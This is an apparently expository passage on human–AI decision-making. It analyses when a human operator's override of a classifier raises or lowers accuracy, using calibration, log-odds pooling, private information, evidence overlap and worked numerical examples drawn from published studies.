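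When the human and the machine disagree about a case with two possible classes, exactly one of them is right. If the human's accuracy is *h*, the machine's is *a*, and their errors are independent, the odds that the machine is the one who is right are *a*(1 − *h*) to *h*(1 − *a*). This equals the machine's overall odds of being right, *a*/(1 − *a*), divided by the human's, *h*/(1 − *h*). The aid's overall odds are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1, and the volunteer's are 84 to 16, or about 5 to 1, so the aid is right in about five disagreements out of seven. In general, the less accurate partner is more likely to be wrong in a disagreement, and so should never override.

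If the machine's accuracy is *a* and the human's is *h*, an operator who overrides a share *q* of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets a team accuracy of *a* − *q*(*a* − *h*). Overriding half of them in the dot task would lower accuracy from 93% to 88.5%. The formula holds even when the human and the machine make some of the same errors, because the share of cases that only the machine gets right always exceeds the share that only the human gets right by *a* − *h*.

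The proof assumes that an answer is equally trustworthy whichever class it names. But an operator who rarely mistakes a hostile object for a friendly one has good reason to trust their "friendly" answers more than their "hostile" ones, so the answer itself indicates how confident they should be.

### The cost of weighing advice

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, applied this kind of reasoning to the expert systems of the 1980s. (The year is that of the online copy, and the paper is more than two decades older.) They imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time unaided. The user considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but can't tell good advice from bad. After a rejection the user has less time left, so their accuracy falls to 40%. The pair is then right on 0.5 × 70%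 + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of problems, which is worse than either alone. Even if rejecting advice took no time, the pair would be right on 65% of problems, and the user would do better to accept every recommendation.

Lehner and colleagues argue that nobody should assume without strong reasons that people accept good advice more often than bad, since this would mean that the weaker problem solver can judge the stronger one before doing any independent work. This seems too strict, because on yes-or-no problems, a user who is right 60% of the time and rejects whatever they disagree with would reject 60% of the wrong advice and only 40% of the right advice. However, that is a ratio of 1.5, and the user would need a ratio of 2.3 to break even with an aid that is 70% accurate.

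The paper's other examples show how well a user must tell correct advice from wrong advice to do better than the aid. A user who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice gets 66% of problems right, which is still less than the aid. If the aid is weaker and is right only 55% of the time, a user who accepts 90% of its correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice gets 68% right, more than either the aid or the user would alone.

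In the remaining example, the user judges their own reliability instead of the aid's. They can tell 70% of the time whether they would solve a problem correctly, and they take the aid's answer whenever they expect to fail. Together they reach 74% accuracy, the only result in the paper that improves on the aid's own 70%. A user who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach 88%. Lehner and colleagues conclude that a user who lacks such knowledge should either always accept the advice or always ignore it. They suggest supplying that knowledge by teaching users how the aid works and building in warnings for situations where its advice is probably wrong.

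### The log-odds rule

When confidence varies from case to case, an operator can compare their own odds with the classifier's for each object. Suppose hostile and friendly objects are equally common and a calibrated classifier is 90% sure that an object is hostile. Its evidence is then nine times as probable for a hostile object as for a friendly one. A calibrated human who is 80% sure that the object is friendly has evidence that is four times as probable for a friendly object as for a hostile one. If the two sets of evidence are independent given the true class, multiplying the odds gives 9 to 4, or a 69% probability, that the object is hostile, so the human should let the label stand.

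If the human is 95% sure, their odds are 19 to 1. The combined odds are then 19 to 9 in favour of "friendly", or 68%, and the human should override. In general, the human should override when their odds against the machine's answer exceed the machine's odds for it. This is called the log-odds rule because statisticians usually add the logarithms of the odds instead of multiplying the odds. For bell-curve evidence, it is the same as the best pooling rule when the human's and the machine's evidence are uncorrelated.

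Now suppose the human is overconfident, and the answers they give with 95% confidence are right only 75% of the time. They override because they put the odds at 19 to 1 that the object is not hostile, which outweighs the classifier's odds of 9 to 1 that it is. But their true odds are only 3 to 1, so there is a 75% chance that the object is hostile, and three out of four such overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

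The rule also needs a correction when one class is rarer than the other. If one object in ten is hostile, someone who had seen nothing would already be 90% sure that an object is friendly. A human who says "friendly" at 95% has therefore added only evidence that is about twice as probable if the object is friendly. A machine that reaches 90% for "hostile" has evidence that is 81 times as probable if the object is hostile. Combining the two and counting the rarity once, instead of once for each party, gives an 81% probability that the object is hostile. This counts against an override, even though the same two statements justified one when the classes were equally common.

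The dot task shows how much varying confidence helps. The table again uses sensitivities of 2 for the human and 3 for the machine and assumes their evidence is independent.

| Whose confidence varies | Best policy for the operator when they disagree | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Never override | 93.3% |
| Only the human's | Override when more than 93% sure | 94.9% |
| Only the machine's | Override when the machine is less than 84% sure | 95.6% |
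| Both | Override when the human's odds exceed the machine's | 96.4% |

For every 1,000 images, an operator who knows only their own confidence corrects about 25 of the classifier's errors and changes about 10 of its correct answers to wrong ones. The operator lets the classifier's answer stand in most disagreements, including more than half of those in which the operator is right.

These figures assume that the operator's confidence follows their evidence perfectly. For such an operator, a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. A cruder sense of one's own reliability may not help at all. Suppose an operator feels sure about half the images, and is right on 92% of those and 76% of the rest. This operator is right 84% of the time overall and scores 0.65 on the same measure of discrimination, about the same as Shi and colleagues'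 panels of human raters. But the aid is right 93% of the time, so if it reports no confidence, this operator should never override it, even when they feel sure.

### How calibrated confidence can mislead

Calibration would have prevented the overconfident override, but it doesn't make overriding safe. An operator can be calibrated even if their confidence doesn't distinguish their correct judgments from their wrong ones at all, like the operator who is 84% confident about every object.

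Calibration can also fail in the cases where the human overrides the machine. It describes the average over all the objects about which the human is, say, 95% sure, but overrides occur only where the machine disagrees. Suppose the human calls 100 objects friendly with 95% confidence, and 95 of them are friendly. If the machine labels only the other five hostile, the human is perfectly calibrated but will be wrong every time they override it.

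Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem affects practically every way of combining calibrated opinions. They consider two or more agents who each give a calibrated probability that a case belongs to the first of two classes. A strategy is any fixed, deterministic function that turns these probabilities into a single label. They call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent in every possible setting, which is a much lower bar than complementary performance.

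By the theorem, every reliable strategy always follows the same agent, except perhaps when another agent is completely certain. (It can also deviate when the favoured agent is at exactly 50%, but this doesn't affect accuracy.) Averaging the probabilities, following the most confident agent, and using the log-odds rule will therefore all sometimes do worse than every agent alone.

The proof constructs a setting in which a given strategy fails. It starts with a combination of probabilities at which the strategy goes against one of the agents, and a batch of objects on which the agents give exactly those probabilities and the strategy is always wrong. For each agent, it then adds objects of the opposite class that this agent can't distinguish from the first batch but the other agents recognise with certainty, using just enough of them to make the agent's stated probability calibrated. On the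 resulting collection, the strategy does worse than the agent it went against and no better than any other. If the strategy goes against each agent at some combination of probabilities, mixing together one such collection for each agent gives a setting in which the strategy does worse than all of them.

Following this recipe for the log-odds rule gives 222 objects:

| Objects | True class | Machine | Human | Result of the log-odds rule |
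|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Hostile | 90% hostile | 95% friendly | Wrong |
| 1 | Friendly | 90% hostile | Certain it is friendly | Right |
| 171 | Friendly | Certainly friendly | 95% friendly | Right |
| 4 | Friendly | 90% hostile | 80% friendly | Wrong |
| 36 | Hostile | 90% hostile | Certain it is hostile | Right |
| 1 | Hostile | Certainly hostile | 80% friendly | Right |

The human and the machine are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the machine gives "hostile" a probability of 90% on 50 objects, and 45 of those are hostile. The machine alone makes 5 errors and the human alone makes 10, but the log-odds rule makes 13. It follows the human on nine objects where the human is wrong, and the machine on four where the machine is wrong.

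This is a contrived collection, and the theorem does not establish how often similar ones occur. In the dot task with independent evidence, the same rule raises accuracy from 93.3% to 96.4%. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on calibration alone. It also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. Peng and colleagues point out that if the aim were a low squared error in the probabilities, averaging the agents' probabilities would never do worse than the worst agent. They leave open whether the theorem extends to more than two classes.

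Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez reach a related result in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They prove that a rational person who weighs a classifier's confidence against their own may be unable to find the best decision policy, even if the classifier's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### What would make an override safe?

A calibrated human who is certain can safely override the machine. If they are 100% sure that each of a group of objects is friendly, the group contains no hostile objects for the machine to find, so its disagreement changes nothing. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the main responsibility for decisions and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. In their worst case, even 99% confidence is not enough to make an override safe. Few people are right every time they feel certain, so in practice the rule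 is a strong safeguard but not quite the guarantee in the theorem.

A human who isn't certain can get some protection against harmful overrides by counting disagreements with the machine. Among 100 objects that a calibrated human calls friendly with 95% confidence, five are hostile. If the machine labels 20 of the 100 hostile, at least 15 of the 20 overrides would be right. More generally, overriding every disagreement in such a group is sure to raise accuracy if the machine disagrees with the human more than twice as often as the human is wrong there. The operator can count disagreements without knowing the true classes, but would need them to check that the human is calibrated.

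It also helps if the human's evidence is independent of the machine's, because the human's 19 to 1 odds then keep their full weight whatever the machine answers, and the log-odds rule is correct. But Peng and colleagues note that nobody can ensure such independence between a human and a machine the way a programmer can build some into a collection of algorithms.

The remaining option is to use records of how the human and the machine have performed together. With enough past cases, an operator can look up how often the human was right when the human was 95% sure of "friendly" and the machine gave "hostile" a 90% probability. That figure would be 68% if the two judgments were independent, but it is zero in the contrived collection above.

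Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use logistic regression to learn from such records how much weight to give each partner's confidence. Each judgment is a number whose sign gives the chosen answer and whose size gives the confidence. The program multiplies each number by that partner's weight, adds the results, and treats the total as the log-odds of the answer. This is the log-odds rule with adjustable weights. A partner whose confidence has been a poor guide to accuracy gets a small weight.

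They tried it on a task in which 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read two versions of a study's abstract and picked the one with the real results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human still improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models.

Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the human and the machine making different errors, and to calibrated confidence. By "calibrated" they mean that accuracy rose with confidence, which is closer to discrimination. They avoided the most accurate models available because a much better machine might leave the human with nothing to add. The program made the final decisions, so the results show that the humans' confidence contained useful information, but not that the humans could have used it themselves.

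Learning where each party is better can require a lot of knowledge. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study systems that assign each case to either a human or a model. They prove that the part of the system that makes the assignment must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each is better. This is harder when the human is more expert, and impossible when the human relies on information that the system can't observe. They also remark that a system with a full description of both parties could make the predictions itself. By contrast, a human who can override the machine can consult their own evidence, but must learn from experience where the machine goes wrong.

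Developers can do some of this work in advance by calibrating the machine separately at each level of the human's confidence. When the machine states 90% confidence, it would then be right 90% of the time, even among objects that the human confidently calls friendly. Nalisnick and colleagues credit Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez with this remedy. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the best decision policy is faster to learn when the human's and the machine's confidence are perfectly aligned.

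### When a less accurate machine makes a better partner

In the dot task, the machine's varying confidence added 2.3 points of accuracy for an operator with no sense of their own reliability. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that informative confidence can even make up for lower machine accuracy.

In the simplest version of their model, the human is equally confident about every case and right with probability *c*. The machine's confidence, measured in log-odds, follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong, with the centres *d* standard deviations apart. A larger *d* means better discrimination. The human keeps their own answer whenever the machine's chance of being right is below *c*, and otherwise takes the machine's. This gives

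team accuracy = *c*[*a*Φ(*s*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*s* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*s*)]

where *s* is the human's log-odds of being right minus the machine's, divided by *d*, minus *d*/2. The first square bracket is the share of cases on which the machine is too unsure to follow. The last term counts the machine's correct answers among the remaining cases.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 volunteers, who watched three-second animations of dots in four colours and named the most common colour. Each volunteer worked with one of five simulated machines. The volunteers answered, saw the machine's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they had a good chance to find out how reliable the machine's confidence was. Their unaided answers were right 55% of the time on average, and the predictions in the table come from putting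 that figure into the formula.

| Machine accuracy | Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | Predicted team accuracy | Observed team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The volunteers made better decisions with the least accurate machine than with three of the more accurate ones. That machine was no more accurate than the volunteers were alone, yet together they were right on 78% of trials, because the volunteers could tell almost exactly when to ignore it from its confidence. With the other machines whose confidence was informative, the volunteers achieved most, but not all, of the predicted accuracy.

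Real machines rarely come close to 0.99. The two language models that Shi and colleagues tested are nearest to the second row, where the volunteers beat the machine by three points. The advantage also depends on a competent human. A human who is no better than chance should always follow the machine and choose the most accurate one available.

How well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones seems to matter about as much as how well the classifier's does. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, reused the photographs and answers from the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. For each image, a program chose the answer from whichever partner, person or classifier, was usually more accurate at the confidence they had given. After adjusting for both partners' accuracy, Li and Steyvers found that pairs did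 better when the person's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, and that this effect was similar in size to the classifier's. Some less accurate people made better partners than more accurate ones.

### When confidence is a poor guide

The formula assumes that the human is as accurate where the machine is unsure as everywhere else. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports results on a wider range of problems, including graduate-level science, factual questions, long texts and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving their users. On 952 test items, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of human raters 49.9%. The human majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. Programs that used confidence to choose between the two answers were right at most 69.3% of the time. The study was far too small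 to distinguish this gain of 0.4 points over GPT-5-mini alone from zero.

One reason is that the humans found the same items hard. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident for the type of task, it was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%. The model's low confidence was a good indicator that its answer might be wrong, but it didn't mean a human would do better.

On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence didn't even help identify its own errors. The researchers tried 39 ways of calculating confidence, including 20 that rescaled it to match accuracy. On a sample of 191 items from across the tasks, the best method gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 81% of the time. On 306 deception transcripts, all 39 methods did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Some of the rescaled versions were still well calibrated on those transcripts,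 with stated confidence only about five percentage points away from actual accuracy on average.

Human and machine errors overlapped little on some of these transcripts, and in one of the three sets the humans were slightly more accurate than the model (83.3% against 81.7%). But when the programs chose between the model and unassisted humans, they were exactly as accurate as the model alone on all three sets, even when they also used the humans' confidence.

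## What can the human know that the machine does not?

If the control tower calls to say that an aircraft is a civilian flight, the operator has good reason to overrule a "hostile" label, however well the classifier uses the radar data. The call is useful only if the operator's judgment helps predict the true class beyond what the machine's output already predicts.

Write *Y* for the true class, *M* for the machine's output (its label and any stated confidence) and *H* for the human's judgment. The condition is that, for at least some values of *M* and *H*,

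P(*Y* | *M*, *H*) ≠ P(*Y* | *M*)

If the two sides are always equal, *Y* and *H* are conditionally independent given *M*, and the human's judgment adds only noise.

This condition is necessary for overrides to raise accuracy, but it isn't enough. In the dot task with independent errors, a volunteer's disagreement lowers the aid's chance of being right from 93% to 72%. The disagreement is informative, but an override helps only when that chance is below 50%.

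Human evidence can also matter more when combined with the machine's than it does alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. If only the machine's flag is known, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, so "healthy" is still the more accurate answer. If the doctor also flags the patient, the chance rises to 83%. The doctor should then change the answer to "ill", although neither flag alone would justify that diagnosis.

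### Three kinds of operator

Some operators see only the machine's output. Their decisions depend on that output and guesswork, so their judgment can't meet the condition. If the machine always gives the more probable class, no override rule can make it more accurate. Otherwise, a fixed rule could correct it, and a programmer could build that rule into the machine.

An operator who sees the same input as the machine can help only where the machine uses that input imperfectly. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) looked for such cases among 500 chest X-rays. Eight leading algorithms and three radiologists judged whether each patient had a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, and overall they did about as well as the algorithms.

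Alur and his co-authors then divided the patients into groups that "look the same" to the algorithms, meaning that within each group every algorithm's answer is at most weakly related to the truth. If a radiologist's answers still vary with the truth within such a group, they contain information that none of the algorithms extracted. The paper proves that a simple regression on the radiologist's judgment then has a lower squared error in that group than any of the algorithms. The improvement is at least four times the squared covariance between the judgment and the truth, minus a small allowance for the algorithms' remaining weak relation to the truth.

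All eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung in every patient in one group of 148, almost 30% of the total. Based on the published rates, 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. The table shows what would have happened if each radiologist's answers had replaced the algorithms' in this group.

| | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
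| Algorithms alone | | | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 72.3% |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm here. This is true on their measure, a correlation that is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer. Measured by accuracy, however, the best two radiologists got one more patient right out of 148, and the third got nine fewer right. The radiologists' readings were informative, but mostly not enough to justify an override. The results may also somewhat overstate how informative the readings were, because the "truth" was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share habits with these three.

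An operator with another source of evidence, such as a second sensor or a schedule of friendly movements, can correct even a classifier that makes perfect use of its own input. Such a source tends to lower the evidence correlation ρ in the pooling formula. Sometimes the extra evidence is just a part of the scene that nobody encoded for the classifier. In another dataset that Alur and colleagues analysed, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The algorithms received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time, and a model built from the features was right 72.2% of the time. But among photographs to which the model gave similar scores, people's guesses helped to predict which groups had succeeded.

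### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of decisive private information. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagines a sociologist with an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict whether the professor will go to the cinema tonight. The equation gives a probability of 90%. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg, and no sensible sociologist would stick with the equation. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the sociologist's data contained none. The sociologist can still use the news because it is common knowledge that people with broken legs don't move around much.

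Meehl was nonetheless a leading advocate of formulas over expert judgment, and the usual reply to his broken-leg example is that people find too many exceptions. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed research on clinicians who were free to depart from a statistical formula. They concluded that the clinicians found too many exceptions, so they made more wrong changes than right ones. They also thought that clinicians who overrode the formula less often might do better than the formula, but nobody had studied this adequately.

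If operators wrongly believe they have decisive information even in a small share of cases, the resulting errors can cancel the benefit of the cases where they do have it. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate overall, and the operator has decisive private information about 2% of objects. These objects are likely to be unusual, so suppose the classifier is only 70% accurate on them. Out of 10,000 objects, the operator has decisive information about 200, and the classifier mislabels 60 of those. Correcting all 60 raises overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

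The classifier is also right about 9,360 of the other 9,800 objects. If the operator overrides 1% of those correct labels, about 94 become errors and accuracy falls by 0.9 points. Team accuracy is then 94.7%, lower than the classifier's own, even though the operator made perfect use of all the private information.

The operator breaks even by spoiling one in 156 of the correct labels on the other objects, and lowers overall accuracy by spoiling more. If the private information were right only 90% of the time, following it on all 200 objects would raise the number of correct labels among them from 140 to 180. The gain in overall accuracy would shrink to 0.4 percentage points, and the operator would break even at one spoiled label in 234.

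This suggests allowing overrides only when the operator can point to a specific fact the machine lacked, such as a call from the tower. The rule would lose any gain from operators who read the radar picture better than the machine. In this example, it would still be worth adopting unless operators' readings of the radar corrected more labels than they made wrong.

### Detecting private information in data

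Comparing people's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't show whether the people have information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an outcome that depends on one recorded feature, one unrecorded feature and chance. An algorithm that uses the recorded feature precisely can be more accurate than an expert who judges both features crudely, even though only the expert has any information about the unrecorded one.

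Their test pairs cases with identical recorded features, or nearly identical ones where necessary. For each pair, a program swaps the expert's two predictions with probability one half. It then counts the errors in the altered data and repeats the process many times. If the expert used only the recorded features, the two predictions in a pair are interchangeable, so swapping them should remove errors about as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the expert was distinguishing cases that any algorithm limited to those features would have to treat alike.

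Alur and his co-authors applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

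The doctors were trying to avoid sending home anyone in danger, and they admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have admitted 73% of those patients. But as predictions of a bad outcome, the doctors' decisions were right only 55% of the time, compared with 79% for the rule. A more cautious rule, admitting everyone with a score above 2, would have admitted 97% of the patients who had a bad outcome and been right 66% of the time.

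The test nonetheless gave strong evidence that the doctors used information beyond the nine items. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine items, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one patient had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the admitted patient was the one with the bad outcome. If the doctors' decisions had depended only on the nine items, the expected number would have been about 22.

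Admission itself might explain part of this, since a patient in hospital is more likely to receive treatment there. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited, because specialists rather than the emergency doctors usually decided on treatment, and because the outcome included readmissions. Even if the doctors did have private information, the test doesn't measure how much it would improve accuracy, or show that the doctors would know when to use it to overrule the score. The result also applies only to algorithms that use only the nine items, so a tenth item might capture what the doctors knew.

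Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the possible gain by imagining a rational agent who sees the case, the human's initial answer and the machine's answer, and who knows how often each is right in every such situation. The agent picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The difference between the agent's accuracy and that of the better partner alone is the most that any way of choosing between the answers could add.

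They applied this to published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The benchmark was barely above the baseline of the machine alone, so the participants had almost nothing to add, and training them in when to override could not have helped much. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with a machine about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the machine alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the machine somewhat too often, but this did little harm. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

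The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because the data then contain only one outcome for each situation. An agent who treats those outcomes as certain always chooses correctly, which inflates the benchmark. Guo and colleagues used this kind of overestimate for their main results. This makes their finding on hotel reviews more convincing, since even an inflated benchmark left little to gain. The room for improvement on the law school questions is less certain, although they reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate that groups similar cases together.

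*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later extended the benchmark to any source of information. It calculates how well a rational agent would do with one partner's decisions alone, then with both partners'. The paper compares five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the truth instead of other radiologists' judgments. The reports added information to every model, and vice versa. A radiologist may know things about a patient that the image doesn't show, so we can't tell whether the reports were better readings of the image or drew on other sources. The paper also scores predictions by squared error, and as the dot task shows, information can improve a probability without ever making an override worthwhile.

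### Counting the same evidence twice

Even an operator with private information usually shares some evidence with the machine. Suppose a doctor knows six facts about a patient and a machine uses four, including three the doctor already has. Together they have seven facts, but a doctor who treats the machine's answer as independent evidence will count the three shared facts twice, as if there were ten. Kong and colleagues studied this mistake, called correlation neglect, in classification.

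Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the machine's facts that the human already has, which they write as λ. Here λ is three quarters. In their model, the human and the machine estimate a quantity instead of choosing a class, and the aim is a low squared error. The strength of each source is its precision, the inverse of its variance. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for that of the human's evidence and τ_M for that of the machine's. The machine alone has an expected error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_M). A human who sees the machine's estimate and neglects the overlap has an expected error of

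1/*T* + 2λτ_M/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_M

The first term is the error if the two sources were independent. The second is the extra error from overlap, which arises partly because the machine has less to add and partly because the human counts shared evidence twice.

The table shows who does best for three example amounts of overlap from Amin and colleagues. In each case, the human's evidence is as strong as the prior knowledge. Machine strength is τ_M divided by τ_H.

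| Overlap λ | Human alone is best | Human with the machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Machine strength below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Machine strength below 0.68 | From 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Machine strength below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the human already knows more than half of the machine's evidence, a weak machine makes the human less accurate. At 85% overlap, either the human or the machine alone is always more accurate than the two together. As in Kong and colleagues' model, these failures come entirely from how the human weighs the evidence.

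The right-hand column matters most to an operator deciding whether to depart from the machine's answer. The less evidence the operator shares with the machine, the stronger the machine's evidence must be before it does better alone. At 5% overlap, the machine's evidence would have to be about eleven times as strong as the operator's. With no overlap, the machine never does better alone, because treating the two sources as independent is then correct.

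Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them, the machine alone must eventually be best. This assumes the machine can become strong enough, but their own model includes facts it can never access. Suppose the machine can access only 30 facts and the human has 30, five of which are the same. Once the machine uses all 30, it has no more facts to acquire, its evidence is as strong as the human's, and the overlap is one sixth. By the paper's formulas, the human with the machine still does better than either alone.

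Nobody has yet measured overlap across different kinds of work, so the model doesn't establish how common such situations are. It predicts that overlap stays roughly constant as a machine improves, if the machine keeps drawing facts at random from the same pool. A new sensor or data feed enlarges the pool and can change the overlap.

### Why not give the machine the information?

If a fact reliably improves decisions, engineers can often add it to the machine's inputs. The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a hospital could add that. Connecting a classifier to the civil flight schedule would reduce the need for an operator who telephones the control tower. The classifier would also be less likely than the operator to see exceptions that don't exist. Even informal information is easier to encode than it used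 to be. For example, the comparison of radiologists' reports with image models used a program that made predictions from the written text.

Some information is harder to supply. A fact may be too rare in past cases for a classifier to learn how much weight to give it, as with the broken leg. This is less of a problem for a language model, which could probably infer from general knowledge that the professor will stay at home, but someone still has to tell it about the leg. A patient may mention blood thinners only when a doctor asks, and, as Alur and colleagues point out, the hospital's records may not list them if the patient has rarely used the health system. Other facts arrive too late. An operator who hears from the control tower seconds before a decision may have time to change the label but not to enter the call into a system that has no field for it.

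## Why does the value of overriding shrink as the machine gets better?

Suppose engineers connect the classifier to the civil flight schedule and its accuracy rises from 95% to 99%. It now mislabels 10 objects in every 1,000, down from 50. An operator who corrected every error and never changed a correct label would now add one percentage point of accuracy instead of five. In general, overriding cannot raise accuracy by more than 1 − *a*, where *a* is the classifier's accuracy.

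The operator also has to be far more selective as the machine improves, because the break-even condition requires *r*/*f* to exceed *a*/(1 − *a*), which rises much faster than accuracy does.

| Machine accuracy | Largest possible gain | *r*/*f* needed to break even | Highest *f* that breaks even if *r* = 60% | Change in accuracy if *r* = 60% and *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 9 | 6.7% | +4.2 points |
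| 95% | 5 points | 19 | 3.2% | +1.1 points |
| 99% | 1 point | 99 | 0.6% | −1.4 points |
| 99.9% | 0.1 points | 999 | 0.06% | −1.9 points |

At 99.9%, an operator who catches 60% of the errors can afford to spoil only about six correct labels in 10,000.

### Operators who keep their old habits

The operator in the last column behaves the same way whatever the machine's accuracy. Setting (1 − *a*)*r* equal to *a*·*f* and solving for *a* gives the point at which such an operator stops helping:

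*a* = *r*/(*r* + *f*)

For *r* = 60% and *f* = 2%, the operator has no net effect on accuracy when the machine is 96.8% accurate. Above that, the operator lowers accuracy. As the machine approaches perfection, the loss approaches *f*, because almost every override then replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

An organisation could easily miss that overrides have started to reduce accuracy. When the classifier improves from 95% to 99%, the team's accuracy rises from 96.1% to 97.6%, so a before-and-after comparison shows an improvement. The organisation would have to compare the team with the new classifier alone to see that overrides now lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

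An ideal operator would override less often after the upgrade. They would demand odds of 99 to 1 against a label before overruling it, instead of 19 to 1, so many disagreements that used to justify an override no longer would.

An operator with a sensitivity of d′_H = 2, who sees the machine's confidence and has evidence independent of the machine's, does best by overriding about 13% of its labels when the machine's sensitivity is also 2, 1.7% at d′_M = 4, and about 0.1% at d′_M = 6. Over that range, *r* falls only from 67% to 57%, but *f* falls from 3.2% to 0.02%, or about one correct label in 5,000 wrongly overridden. Someone who occasionally presses the wrong button cannot keep *f* that low, and people also tend to miss errors when errors are rare.

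### The best possible gain

As the machine gets better, even an operator who adjusts perfectly adds less. The pooling formula gives the most that a human with a sensitivity of 2 could contribute.

| d′_M | Machine accuracy | Gain if ρ = 0 | Share of errors removed | Gain if ρ = 0.3 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 8.0 points | 50% | 5.1 points | 32% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 3.1 points | 47% | 1.3 points | 19% |
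| 4 | 97.7% | 1.0 points | 44% | 0.22 points | 10% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.27 points | 43% | 0.024 points | 4% |
| 6 | 99.87% | 0.06 points | 42% | 0.0008 points | 0.6% |

With an evidence correlation of 0.3, the gain disappears altogether at d′_M = 6.7. The human's contribution depends on d′_H − ρ·d′_M, so if ρ is positive and stays fixed, a good enough machine always brings it to zero, at

d′_M = d′_H/ρ

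For this human, if the correlation with the machine is 0.5, overriding stops improving accuracy once the machine reaches d′_M = 4, where it is 97.7% accurate. If the correlation is 0.4, about what Steyvers and colleagues found between people and image networks, overriding stops helping once the machine is 99.4% accurate.

But ρ can change as the machine improves. Amin and colleagues model each observer as adding up facts. If each fact alone gives a d′ of 1, an observer with *n* facts has a d′ of √*n*. A human with four facts then has a d′ of 2, and a machine with nine has a d′ of 3. If they share two facts, ρ is 2/√(4 × 9), or 0.33, and the human can remove 16% of the machine's errors.

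When the machine grows to 36 facts, its d′ rises to 6. If it still has only two of the human's four facts, ρ falls to 0.17 and the human can remove 13% of its errors, almost as large a share as before. If it has also gained the human's other two facts, ρ is still 0.33, which equals d′_H/d′_M, so the human adds nothing. In this model, then, a correlation that stays fixed while the machine improves means that the machine is gaining facts the human already has.

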